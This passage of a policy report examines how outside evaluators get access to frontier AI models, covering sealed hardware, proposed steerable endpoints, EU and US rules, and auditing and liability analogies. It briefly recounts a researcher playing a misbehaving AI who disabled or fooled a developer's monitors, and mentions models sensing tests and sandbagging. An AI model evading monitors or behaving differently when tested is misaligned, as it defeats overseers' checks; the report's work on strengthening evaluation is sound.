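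On-site work allows evaluators to use the developer's own machines and tools. Other industries make such visits safer with document rooms, escorts and background checks. Frontier developers have also tried on-site work. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how a researcher working inside Anthropic played a misbehaving AI and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming, as they can read a model's reasoning. An outsider could not have run this experiment through an ordinary API.

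Hosting dozens of evaluators on site would be hard, and *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) argues that routine scrutiny needs technical infrastructure that works at scale. On-site work may also reveal an evaluator's private tests to the developer. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current methods protect evaluators' secrets especially poorly.

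The sealed hardware that could reveal a swapped model can also protect both sides' secrets. The developer and the evaluator first approve the code that will run in this enclave. The hardware confirms that it has loaded that code, receives the model's weights from one side and the test questions from the other, and runs the test without letting either side look inside. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, announced that Google DeepMind had done this with a proprietary model. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model from an older generation, according to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* by OpenMined, the nonprofit that wrote the software. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) ran one test with unpublished prompts, and Singapore's AI safety institute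 ran another. A 2024 trial by Anthropic and the UK institute had used only GPT-2 and public data.

Google's pilot made testing more private but didn't give evaluators deeper access to the model. Google and OpenMined describe only tests with prompts, which evaluators could also have sent through an API. In principle, an enclave could run a program that reads the model's activations and releases only a score. But enclaves make supervision harder. Hurel and colleagues recommend that developers log evaluators' sessions and review their queries for signs of theft or misuse, which is difficult if the developer can't see the prompts.

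With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer would run the test itself and prove that it had reported the result honestly. It would first publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights. After the test, it would produce a proof that the model with this fingerprint gave the reported answers to the test questions, and anyone could check the proof without learning the weights. This remains a proposal for frontier models because the tools are too inefficient for such large calculations. The proof would show only that the developer ran a particular test correctly, not that the test could detect the danger.

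Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) proposes "steerable endpoints". The developer would find a pattern in the model's activations that represents the suspicion of being tested. An evaluator could then weaken that pattern through an API without seeing the activations. Anthropic staff have steered Claude models this way, but offering this control to outsiders is still a proposal. The evaluator would have to trust that the control did what the developer claimed. It could partly check this by seeing whether the model's outputs mentioned tests less often, though the suspicion can be present without appearing in the outputs.

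### Should outsiders get what insiders get?

Apollo and AVERI, which wrote the proposal together, want developers and governments to adopt a broader rule that would cover steering and other kinds of access. Under the rule, if a developer's own testers used a certain kind of access to look for loss of control, outside evaluators would get functionally equivalent access. The developer could refuse only by showing that the access was unnecessary or that an alternative worked as well. Under OpenAI's current policy, by contrast, the company judges when an evaluation requires deeper access.

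With such a rule, no one would have to decide in advance which methods are worth using. A developer that uses a method to test its own model would struggle to argue that the method is useless to others.

But a developer could object that it employs its own testers, doesn't share them with rivals and controls their computers. Apollo's rule requires equivalent rather than identical access, which partly addresses this objection. An outsider could use the same method through an API or on the developer's premises without holding the weights.

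The rule could also discourage developers from using powerful new tests, since they would then have to share them. A developer that did no white-box testing would not have to let outsiders do any. To prevent this, Apollo Research also proposes a minimum level of access, including the ability to fine-tune the model and view its activations, regardless of what testing the developer does.

The proposal suggests that governments could write the standard into guidelines or procurement rules, but it does not name anyone to settle disputes over whether a developer has justified an exception. If developers judged their own exceptions, the rule might change little.

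### Whose cost has to be reasonable?

Kraakman's condition of "reasonable cost" refers to what a gatekeeper spends to detect a problem. In AI testing, the evaluator pays to build and run tests, while the developer pays to give access to the model and secure it. Counting only one party's spending can make detection seem much cheaper than it is.

In 2024, AI Lab Watch, a blog about AI companies' safety practices, put the work behind a set of dangerous-capability tests at roughly 10,000 hours, or about five years for one person, though evaluators can reuse the tests on later models. The blog also quoted Anthropic's statement that working with METR had required "significant science and engineering support on our end". Anthropic had not explained why, and AI Lab Watch doubted that merely sharing an API could be so difficult. It accepted that early access increases the risk of leaks about release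 dates and new features.

| Cost | Who bears it | Available figure |
|---|---|---|
| Building a set of tests | Evaluator | Roughly 10,000 hours |
| Running long cyber tasks | Evaluator, unless the developer gives free access | About $10 per attempt, according to the UK institute |
| Keeping the developer's secrets safe | Both | None |
| Setting up and supervising access | Developer | None |
| Free use of the model | Developer | $600,000 worth in three weeks, in the theft from METR |
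| Slower processing in sealed hardware | Developer | Less than 3%, in a trial with a small model |
| Delayed release | Developer | None |

METR did not immediately recognize the stolen usage as abnormal, so the theft gives a rough idea of how much free usage a large evaluator can consume. But $600,000 is what a customer would have paid, and the computing probably cost the developer less.

A company has to protect its weights from thieves whether or not it admits evaluators, so only the additional security counts as a cost of outside testing. Hurel and colleagues propose making developers responsible for all the technical controls, such as sealed hardware and expiring credentials, and having developers and evaluators share most of the other duties. Outside testing might delay a release if it adds a month just before launch, but a four-month stay like Apollo's at OpenAI need not hold up any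 particular release.

The case for more attempts, more time and fine-tuning through an API is therefore fairly strong, even without complete figures. Charnock and colleagues think such access is unlikely to pose significant security risks and that existing safeguards can handle most of the remaining risk. The benefits of full white-box access are less certain, and its main costs are unknown. OpenAI had outsiders review its worst-case tests of gpt-oss rather than repeat them, because few groups outside the major companies had the infrastructure and expertise to do so.

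The developer may also pay the evaluator's share of the cost. OpenAI offers to compensate all its outside assessors with money or free usage, and says that payment never depends on the results. Some assessors decline. For those who accept, how much testing they can afford depends largely on how much the developer is willing to spend.

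## What access do laws and standards require?

Neither European nor American law gives a private evaluator a right to test a frontier model. The European Union's code of practice comes closest, because companies that sign it promise to give outside evaluators adequate access, information and time. Since August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has also had the power to demand access for itself or for experts it appoints. State laws in California and New York require developers to disclose how they use outside evaluators but don't require them to use any. Federal testing in the United States is voluntary.

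### What the EU code promises

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose models pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced general-purpose models. Companies can show that they comply with those duties by signing a voluntary code of practice. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the list. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act but has to show this another way.

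Two appendices to the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) deal with access. Appendix 3.4 lists what the teams that evaluate a model must receive:

- **Access to the model.** This includes, "as appropriate", activations, gradients, token probabilities, the chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards.
- **Information.** Examples are the system prompt, relevant training data and past test results.
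- **Time.** The team must be able to design or adapt its tests, debug them, run them and analyze the results competently.
- **Resources.** The team needs enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and engineers who can find bugs or refusals that lower the scores.

Appendix 3.5 requires signatories to have independent outside evaluators test the model too, and to give them adequate access, information, time and resources "pursuant to Appendix 3.4". The list in Appendix 3.4 therefore covers outside evaluators as well as the developer's own staff. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarizes the two appendices the same way. Developers may not store or analyze the inputs and outputs of outside tests without the evaluator's permission, which helps evaluators keep their test questions private.

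The code is less clear about how much access is "adequate". Its glossary defines "including" as introducing the minimum that a term requires, so activations and gradients are part of that minimum. But "as appropriate" lets a developer argue that a particular test doesn't need them.

The rules on elicitation strengthen the evaluator's case. Under Appendix 3.2, evaluations must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, for example by fine-tuning the model or adjusting rate limits, and must at least match what relevant attackers could do. An evaluator with a tightly limited API could rarely meet that standard. Charnock and colleagues match their access level AL1 to the code's best practice, AL2 to the state of the art, and AL3 to more innovative methods. If outside tests must be state-of-the-art, the minimum for a major release is probably close to AL2, which combines grey-box access with substantial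 information about the model. A developer could reply that its own staff already do the state-of-the-art testing and that outsiders only need to supplement it, and the appendices don't settle whether that is enough.

An evaluator must also be independent. The glossary rules out anyone with "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer. A firm that earns most of its income from one developer would probably fail this test. METR's position is less clear, because it refuses payment but relies on developers for access and free usage.

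### Is 20 business days a duty?

The duty is to give evaluators enough time to do the work competently, considering the risk and how new the method is. The 20 days are a guideline for meeting that duty. According to the appendix, "at least 20 business days is appropriate" for most risks and methods. The appendix introduces this figure with "For example"; under the glossary's definition, "including" would have made it a minimum.

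A team rerunning an automated test it has used on five earlier models might reasonably need less than 20 days, while a study with human participants would need far more. A six-day test is therefore not automatically a breach, but the developer should be able to explain why six days were enough.

A developer may have to tell the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, what access it gave outside evaluators. According to the code as given in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a signatory must send the AI Office a report on each new model, normally by the time the model goes on the market. The report must describe the access and resources that outside evaluators received, unless the evaluators send this information themselves. It must also explain whether and how their findings influenced the decision to release the model. The AI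 Office can therefore compare developers' practices even when this information isn't public.

### When can a developer skip outside testing?

Appendix 3.5 has two exceptions. A developer doesn't need outside evaluators if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must either have been on the market before the code appeared in July 2025 or have passed a full risk assessment. The developer must also know it well and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

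1. The developer foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant, state-of-the-art benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
3. No known difference between the models, for example in architecture or safeguards, could be expected to raise the risk materially.

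A smaller, cheaper version of an existing model could qualify, but a new flagship model usually could not because it would score higher. If the benchmarks are too easy, however, two models can both score close to 100% even though one is much more capable. Anthropic's standard cybersecurity tests had reached roughly that point with Claude Opus 4.6. The code requires a wide safety margin for measurement errors, so a developer should not rely on tests like these.

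The other exception applies when a developer can't find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. The developer may go ahead without one, but must account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Appendix 3.5 has no rule for an evaluator that accepts the work but can't reach a conclusion, as happened when Apollo tested Opus 4.6.

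### Access after release and before it

The code is more specific about models already on the market. Signatories must give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on sale, its chain of thought, and the version of it with the fewest safeguards. The "similarly safe" exception applies too. Developers must publish their criteria for choosing evaluators, so outsiders can at least apply.

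These evaluators also have some protection if they publish unfavorable findings. A developer must not retaliate against them by legal or technical means, as long as they follow rules such as not deliberately disrupting the service. It must not delay publication for more than 30 business days after learning of the findings, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary. By contrast, the contract terms that OpenAI published in 2025 require evaluators to get its written approval before publishing.

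The code gives outsiders much less help in testing models that a company keeps for its own staff. Signatories must complete the full assessment, which includes outside evaluators, at least before they put a model on the market. Earlier in development, they must run lighter tests at chosen points, but these tests need not follow the appendices on access. The code might therefore never require outside testing of an internal model like Anthropic's Model 2.

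Changes to a released model are better covered. A developer that deliberately changes a model in a way that materially affects its capabilities or propensities must update its assessment of the model before selling the changed version, though it can reuse the parts that still apply.

### What the Commission can demand

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a model without the developer's invitation. According to the Commission's *Article 92*, its AI Office may do so when other information is not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or when it wants to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the EU's scientific panel. The office must first consult a board of member states' representatives. A developer that refuses access faces fines. The power to evaluate models has applied since August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's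 *Article 92*.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out what the Commission may ask for, including the model's weights, its source code, the computers that run it, and the ability to inspect and change its state during use. Access may extend to "all levels of access granted to employees". The Commission can set a deadline and minimum speeds, and can require the developer to switch off logging that would reveal what the testers are doing. Developers must also remove technical limits that would materially impede the evaluation, presumably including low caps on requests. The regulation took effect on August 10, according to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

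This is close to AL3 access. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues could not find any outside evaluator piloting that level of access on a closed model. The Commission can also temporarily keep a model off the EU market if it finds an apparent breach of the Act and an urgent risk of serious damage, even before it opens formal proceedings.

A private evaluator can use these powers only if the Commission appoints it. When the Commission judges an expert's independence, it must consider any contracts the expert had with the developer, or with other developers, over at least the previous 12 months. This could count against the groups with the most experience of frontier models, such as METR and Apollo Research, but it doesn't automatically exclude them. The Commission may also appoint members of its scientific panel directly.

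The code provides for outside testing of each major new model before release. The Commission's power is better suited to investigating a particular concern, because the AI Office must first have grounds to act, consult the board and set a deadline.

### California and New York

The main duties in California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), such a developer must publish a safety framework that includes its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, it must also summarize "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A developer that used no third-party evaluators could comply with this requirement by reporting that.

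The California State Assembly's *SB 53* describes an earlier, stricter version of the bill that would have required annual third-party audits from 2030 to check whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The delay was meant to give the young auditing industry time to grow.

Two other provisions of SB 53 could still help evaluators. A large developer must comply with its own published framework, so if the framework promises outsiders 20 days with each new model, the state can enforce that promise. The prospect of enforcement may also discourage developers from making precise promises. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. It doesn't expressly limit the ban to public statements, so the ban could arguably cover assurances developers give evaluators in private. But the law exempts statements made reasonably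 and in good faith, so an honest mistake would probably not break it.

New York's RAISE Act is very similar. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the two laws require identical frameworks and transparency reports. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Unlike earlier drafts, the final version does not require third-party audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

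New York's law lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*). It gives private parties no right to sue, so an evaluator that a developer turned away would have no claim under it. A developer can also still argue that someone else, possibly an evaluator, was responsible for a harm.

### Federal agreements

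The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, gets access through voluntary agreements with individual developers. These agreements do not give access to private evaluators. The center is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the center's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence.

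The separate, voluntary federal testing scheme covers models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, August 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*), so joining it would not give anyone more time to test for biological risks.

Governments can restrict access as well as widen it. The Trump administration asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the UK AI Security Institute new models before release, but has dropped the request, according to a newspaper report relayed in October by The Straits Times (*US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). The request may explain why the institute reportedly lost access to both companies' new models in September.

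The latest American commitments come from the companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed voluntary safety commitments at the White House on September 29 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported on December 6 that AI companies had agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. Hiring an auditor does not in itself determine what the auditor may see.

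| Rule | What the developer owes | To whom | If the developer doesn't comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, before release | Adequate access, information, time and resources | Outside evaluators it selects | The AI Office can question whether it complies with the AI Act |
| EU code, after release | Free access, including to a version with few safeguards | Outside evaluators who meet published criteria | Same |
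| AI Act, Article 92 | Whatever access the evaluation needs | The Commission and its experts | Fines |
| California's SB 53 | A description of how it uses outside evaluators | The public | Civil penalties |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Same as in California | The public | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| US federal testing | Only what it agrees to | Government agencies | No fine for declining to take part |

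### Voluntary standards

Evaluators have also written their own standard, the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1, which sets "minimum operating conditions" for outside evaluations. Under the standard, as quoted by Charnock and colleagues, evaluators should have "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". The access required therefore depends on the question. An evaluator may need only prompts and a helpful-only version to find out whether a model can write malware, but may need to fine-tune the model to find out whether it is sandbagging.

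This flexibility prevents developers from treating a fixed list as the maximum access they must provide. But Charnock and colleagues point out that neither AEF-1 nor the EU code specifies when each kind of access is necessary. A developer and an evaluator can both accept AEF-1 and still disagree about whether a test requires access to activations. The evaluator can then only decline the work or report that its access was insufficient.

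*Frontier AI Auditing* defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can judge how much confidence an audit deserves. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take on trust. Access should be proportional to the level, and can include model internals, training processes, records of how the company uses its computing power, and interviews with staff. The entries for AAL-3 and AAL-4 in the last column are inferences from what those audits are supposed to establish.

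| Level | What the audit can support | Access it presupposes |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Conclusions mainly about one system, relying heavily on what the company provides | The best that evaluators were getting in January 2026, such as pre-release testing with some non-public information |
| AAL-2 | A broader view of risks across the company, with less reliance on its statements | More non-public information, such as internal records and staff interviews |
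| AAL-3 | Conclusions about the full range of systems and practices, with few assumptions | Deep access across the company, and ways to check most of its claims |
| AAL-4 | Confidence that the company is not hiding anything important | Independent proof that the models and records shown are genuine and complete |

The proposal recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. METR's work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which relied on a list of unverified answers from OpenAI, fits AAL-1. Its later study of research speed at Anthropic used the kind of internal data that AAL-2 calls for, but covered only one risk.

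### How the record compares

Most documented tests before release were shorter than the 20 days suggested in the EU code. Outside evaluators had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, two months after the code appeared, and METR had 10 business days with Claude Opus 5.5 a year later. Neither case was necessarily a breach, because the 20 days are only a guideline and the developer may have arranged other tests. The embedded teams at Anthropic and OpenAI have more time and deeper access, but only because the companies invited them.

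## Can liability work when the developer decides what the evaluator sees?

Liability can only partly work. It gives an evaluator a reason to try harder, but extra effort helps only with dangers that the evaluator's access would let it find. Beyond that point, more liability makes testing more expensive without making it better, unless it also gets the developer to grant more access. Financial auditors face a similar problem when a client withholds records, and they have professional rules for how to respond. Those rules work because companies need an auditor's opinion, whereas AI developers can usually release a model without an opinion from an evaluator.

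### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous, and the evaluator's test never raises a false alarm. If the model is dangerous, the test reveals this with probability *d*. After a clean result, the chance that the model is dangerous is

0.1(1 − *d*) / [0.1(1 − *d*) + 0.9].

If the developer's restrictions keep *d* at or below 30%, a clean result lowers the chance of danger from 10% to about 7.2% at best. If fuller access allows a *d* of 90%, a clean result can lower that chance to about 1.1%.

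Now suppose an undetected danger causes harm one time in ten, and the evaluator then owes $100 million. Its expected liability per test is

0.1 × (1 − *d*) × 0.1 × $100 million = $1 million × (1 − *d*).

This comes to $0.7 million with the 30% ceiling and $0.1 million with the 90% ceiling. The evaluator can't reduce its liability below these amounts however hard it works, and the $0.6 million difference between them depends entirely on the developer.

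A low ceiling also gives the evaluator less reason to test. Suppose each $100,000 of testing finds half of the discoverable dangers that earlier testing missed. The table shows how much each round of testing would reduce the evaluator's expected liability.

| Round of testing, at $100,000 each | Saving with a 30% ceiling | Saving with a 90% ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| First | $150,000 | $450,000 |
| Second | $75,000 | $225,000 |
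| Third | $37,500 | $112,500 |
| Fourth | $18,750 | $56,250 |

An evaluator that minimizes its costs will stop after one round with the low ceiling, detecting 15% of dangerous models, and after three rounds with the high ceiling, detecting 79%. Multiplying the damages by ten would persuade the evaluator with poor access to pay for four rounds, which would raise detection to 28%. But its minimum expected liability would also rise tenfold, to $7 million per test.

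Real ceilings are less rigid, and nobody knows what *d* is for an actual test. Liability might push an evaluator to work around a restriction, for example with the varied prompting that worked well in AuditBench. But it can't help the evaluator detect a skill that the model acquires after the checkpoint the evaluator tested.

### How evaluators might respond

An evaluator facing this liability could raise its price. In the example, it would have to charge an extra $0.7 million for a test with poor access but only $0.1 million for one with good access. A developer would therefore give good access if doing so cost it less than the $0.6 million it would save. In this way, the evaluator's liability would affect the developer, which controls the ceiling on what the evaluator can detect. But this wouldn't work with METR, which charges developers nothing. A developer could also hire a cheap evaluator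 with few assets, which would go bankrupt if it had to pay.

Hamdani's *Gatekeeper Liability* (2003) identified another problem with higher prices. If gatekeepers can't tell honest clients from dishonest ones, they charge everyone for the average risk. Honest clients may then leave the market to avoid paying for others' wrongdoing, while the wrongdoers stay. In the example, 10 models in 100 are dangerous. If the developers of half the safe models stop hiring evaluators, 10 of the remaining 55 are dangerous, and the expected liability per test with poor access rises from $0.7 million to about $1.3 million. The higher price may then drive out more developers. Langenbucher notes that Hamdani also considered that the whole market might collapse or that little might change.

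This sorting may be weaker in AI, since developers often don't know whether their own models are dangerous. However, developers can leave more easily because outside tests are mostly voluntary.

Evaluators might also refuse the work. Cunningham points out that auditors long resisted taking responsibility for detecting fraud, and that gatekeepers fear that showing they can perform a task may expose them to liability. An AI evaluator might keep testing for common, easily measured skills but stop testing for rare sabotage, where it is most likely to miss something. Many evaluators could not afford a large judgment anyway. METR raised about $71 million in six months of 2026, which would not cover a single payment of $100 million.

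An easier response is to qualify the opinion by stating what the test could not have found. This helps readers if the statement is specific, but lawyers may turn it into the same standard paragraph in every report. According to *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, a well-known flaw of such liability is that gatekeepers may put more effort into escaping it than into preventing wrongdoing.

Finally, an evaluator that is liable only for missed dangers could protect itself by calling every borderline model dangerous. Real tests produce false alarms, which the example ruled out. Langenbucher expects liability to push AI gatekeepers toward excessive and inefficient monitoring.

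### Strict liability or negligence?

The calculations above assume strict liability, under which the evaluator pays whenever it misses a danger that later causes harm. Under negligence, it would pay only if it had also taken less than reasonable care. A careful evaluator would then owe nothing with either ceiling, as long as courts judged it by what it could have done with the access it had.

In *Strict Liability for Gatekeepers*, Partnoy (2004) defended his proposal for strict liability, which was meant to avoid costly disputes about fault. John Coffee, another legal scholar, had also proposed a form of strict liability, but the two disagreed about how to limit it. Coffee wanted to cap liability at a multiple, such as ten, of the gatekeeper's highest recent annual revenue from the client. METR's cap would be zero under this formula because it has no such revenue from the developers it evaluates.

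Partnoy would make the gatekeeper pay a percentage of the client's damages. The gatekeeper would choose a percentage at or above a legal minimum and have to disclose it. Partnoy argues that this would give investors a simple measure of how strongly the gatekeeper stood behind the client. In AI testing, the percentage might also reveal poor access, since an evaluator that had seen little would presumably choose the minimum.

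But a percentage low enough for an evaluator to afford may be too low to motivate it. If the evaluator in the example owed 5% of the damages, its minimum expected liability with poor access would fall from $700,000 to $35,000 per test. Its first $100,000 of testing would then save it only $7,500. Even with good access, it would save only $22,500, so liability alone would not give it enough reason to test.

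Hamdani supported strict liability only under certain conditions. As Langenbucher reads the argument, it assumes that gatekeepers can shift the risk to clients at no cost and that gatekeeper liability is still necessary, and it holds that negligence is best if regulators are perfectly informed. None of these conditions fits AI testing well, because evaluators that take no fees can't pass on the cost and regulators don't know how much testing is enough.

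Langenbucher notes that few people have proposed strict liability for AI gatekeepers, and rejects it for three reasons. First, AI has no settled equivalents of accounting concepts such as "going concern", so gatekeepers can't know in advance what counts as a mistake. Second, new firms have little reputation to lose and may prefer to please their clients. Third, the public may assume that a certificate covers much more than the gatekeeper examined, which would expose the gatekeeper to lawsuits it can't reasonably defend. Although Langenbucher had compliance checks in mind, the first and third reasons apply at least as strongly to tests for dangerous capabilities. The second applies less to an established group like METR.

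A negligence standard doesn't hold evaluators liable for dangers they could not have found, but it makes excuses easier. Eckstein and Shapira, in *Compliance Gatekeepers*, describe this problem among the outside advisers who help companies obey the law. When something goes wrong, managers say they relied on the advisers, and the advisers say they relied on what managers told them. The people harmed can rarely prove otherwise because the company holds the documents. After an AI disaster, the developer could similarly say that independent experts had tested the model, and the experts could say they did their best in the week they had.

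Courts could close this gap by treating evaluators as careless simply for accepting inadequate access. Such judgments can be unpredictable, as a European breast implant scandal recounted by Langenbucher shows. The French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) used cheap industrial silicone instead of medical silicone. TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, had assessed PIP for the safety mark that medical devices need in Europe. A plaintiff argued that TÜV should have made unannounced inspections, and that PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud.

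In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that certifiers of medical devices had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine individual devices or read business records. It left liability to national law. Germany's highest civil court then found that the certifier TÜV had been entitled to rely on documents from the breast implant maker PIP. French courts found that TÜV had issued its certificates without enough care, which opened the way to compensation for thousands of victims. The EU now requires certifiers to make unannounced visits.

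An AI evaluator that relied on a developer's assurances might therefore be liable in one country but not in another. It would also have a better excuse than TÜV if it had asked to see more and the developer had refused.

A court could instead divide the blame between the developer and the evaluator. Eckstein and Shapira would combine stronger liability for compliance advisers with capped damages and comparative negligence, which reduces what one party owes in proportion to the others' fault. In the example, $0.6 million of the evaluator's $0.7 million minimum liability comes from poor access, so a court that knew these numbers could assign six-sevenths of it to the developer. A real court would have to estimate what a better test would have found, probably from conflicting expert testimony.

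### What auditors do when a client restricts them

Financial auditors have detailed rules for when a client limits what they can examine. The latest version of the international rules from IAASA, the Irish audit regulator, applies to accounting periods that start on or after December 15, 2026. Under *ISA 210* (2026), which covers the terms of the engagement, the client must agree to provide all the relevant information it knows of, anything else the auditor requests for the audit, and unrestricted access to staff. *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 705* (2026) covers restrictions that appear after the auditor has accepted the work. The last column of the table gives the nearest equivalents in AI testing, which no comparable professional rule requires.

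| Restriction | What the auditor must do | Nearest equivalent in AI testing |
|---|---|---|
| The proposed terms are so narrow that the auditor expects to be unable to give an opinion | Refuse the audit, unless the law requires the auditor to accept it | Decline a test that is too short to support any conclusion |
| Managers impose a serious restriction during the audit | Ask them to remove it; if they refuse, tell the board and look for other evidence | Ask for more access, then try other tests |
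| The missing evidence could hide a significant error, but only in a limited part of the accounts | Give a qualified opinion, which approves the accounts "except for the possible effects" of the problem | Report on cyberattack skills but give no conclusion about biology |
| The missing evidence could hide significant errors throughout the accounts | Withdraw; if that is impossible, issue a disclaimer, which states that the auditor gives no opinion | Give no assessment, as Apollo did with Claude Opus 4.6 |

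The American rule is stricter about restrictions that clients impose. Under *AS 3105* (2017), a standard set by the US audit regulator, the PCAOB, an auditor should ordinarily disclaim an opinion if the client significantly limits the audit. These limits can include restrictions on the timing of the auditor's work, so a similar rule for AI would cover a test that the developer's schedule cut short.

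Both regulators also control the wording of the auditor's report, and AI evaluators could borrow several of these rules:

- **The auditor must explain what might be wrong.** The PCAOB does not accept an opinion that merely makes an exception for "the above-mentioned limitation". The exception has to concern the possible effects on the accounts. An AI evaluator following this rule would write that the model might be able to help with a biological attack and that its test could not have shown this, instead of just noting that it had three days.
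- **The auditor describes the limits of the audit.** The PCAOB says that this is not the client's job. In AI, by contrast, the developer's system card is often the main public account of an outside test.
- **A disclaimer can't come with partial reassurance.** IAASA does not let an auditor disclaim an opinion on the accounts as a whole and approve one part of them in the same report. In AI, such a rule could stop a developer from quoting the encouraging half of an inconclusive test.

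The PCAOB also distinguishes evidence the auditor could not get from evidence that does not yet exist. If a company is waiting for the result of a lawsuit, conclusive evidence does not exist yet, and the auditor may still be able to give a clean opinion. But if the evidence exists and managers withhold it, the auditor should qualify the opinion or decline to give one. AI evaluators could make the same distinction. Sometimes a developer forbids fine-tuning that would probably settle the question, and other times nobody has a reliable test for the danger. Readers need to know about both, but only the developer's restriction is a reason to penalize it.

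### Where the parallel fails

Financial auditors and outside AI evaluators both report on something the client controls, and both may have to say they saw too little. The main difference is that a listed company must file audited accounts, so its managers usually want to resolve an auditor's disclaimer by producing the records. An AI developer can release its model even when the evaluator says it saw too little, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.6.

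Auditors can also bypass managers and raise concerns with the board, where a committee of independent directors often oversees the audit. Langenbucher proposes an equivalent link between AI companies and their gatekeepers to help programmers, lawyers and directors understand one another. Such a committee could ask managers why an evaluator had received six days instead of twenty, but it would only matter if its members were willing to delay a release.

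Even in auditing, where the rules are well developed, people who relied on bad accounts often can't recover their losses from the auditor. Langenbucher notes that neither American nor German law has adopted strict liability of auditors to outside investors, despite the frauds at Enron and Wirecard. In 1931, the American judge Benjamin Cardozo warned against liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". A dangerous AI model could harm many more people than the number who read a company's accounts, and most of those harmed would never have seen the evaluator's report.

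### Making the developer pay for secrecy

A more direct approach is to penalize developers that withhold access. Australian company law does this for audits. According to the AUASB's auditing standard *ASA 210*, company officers must let the auditor see the books and provide any information, explanation or help the auditor is entitled to. Managers who restrict the audit may be breaking the law. Private AI evaluators have no similar legal backing.

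In the example, if $100 million is a fair measure of the damage, raising the ceiling from 30% to 90% prevents up to $0.6 million in expected harm per test. Fuller access is worth requiring if its total cost to everyone involved is lower than that. If the damage were $10 billion, the figure would be $60 million. Deciding what the developer owes is the hard part, because an evaluator might ask for a tool that the developer has to build, whereas an auditor asks for records that every company keeps. A penalty would be easiest to enforce for things that developers already have, such as the final checkpoint, a helpful-only version and higher request limits.

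Lawmakers could also create a presumption against developers that refuse reasonable requests for access. If a model later caused harm, the court would assume that the missing test would have revealed the danger, and the developer would have to prove otherwise. Langenbucher describes a similar rule in EU product liability law, under which courts must presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, when either would be excessively difficult for the victim to prove. This rule depends on the difficulty of proof, so lawmakers would have to extend it to cover refused access.

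Such a presumption would build on developers' existing liability. According to an article in Lawfare, a frontier developer may have to pay under current American law if it carelessly develops, stores or releases a system that causes physical harm or property damage. The presumption would also address Ramakrishnan's worry that lawsuits discourage investigation, because a developer could no longer protect itself by making sure that nobody investigated. But it would apply only after someone was harmed, and no company could pay for the worst disasters.

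In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) objects to letting developers choose their safety auditors because of the conflict of interest. Weil would require developers to buy liability insurance, so that insurers would lose money if they underestimated the risk. An insurer could also charge more when a developer restricts testing, so the developer would have to pay more or grant fuller access. In the example, insuring a model before overheads would cost about $720,000 if it passed the restricted test and about $110,000 if it passed the fuller test.

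But insurers may not want this business. *Frontier AI Auditing* mentions that some have asked governments for permission to exclude AI risks from their policies. Insurers also have little data for pricing a catastrophe that has never happened. And an insurer competing for customers might accept a weak test.

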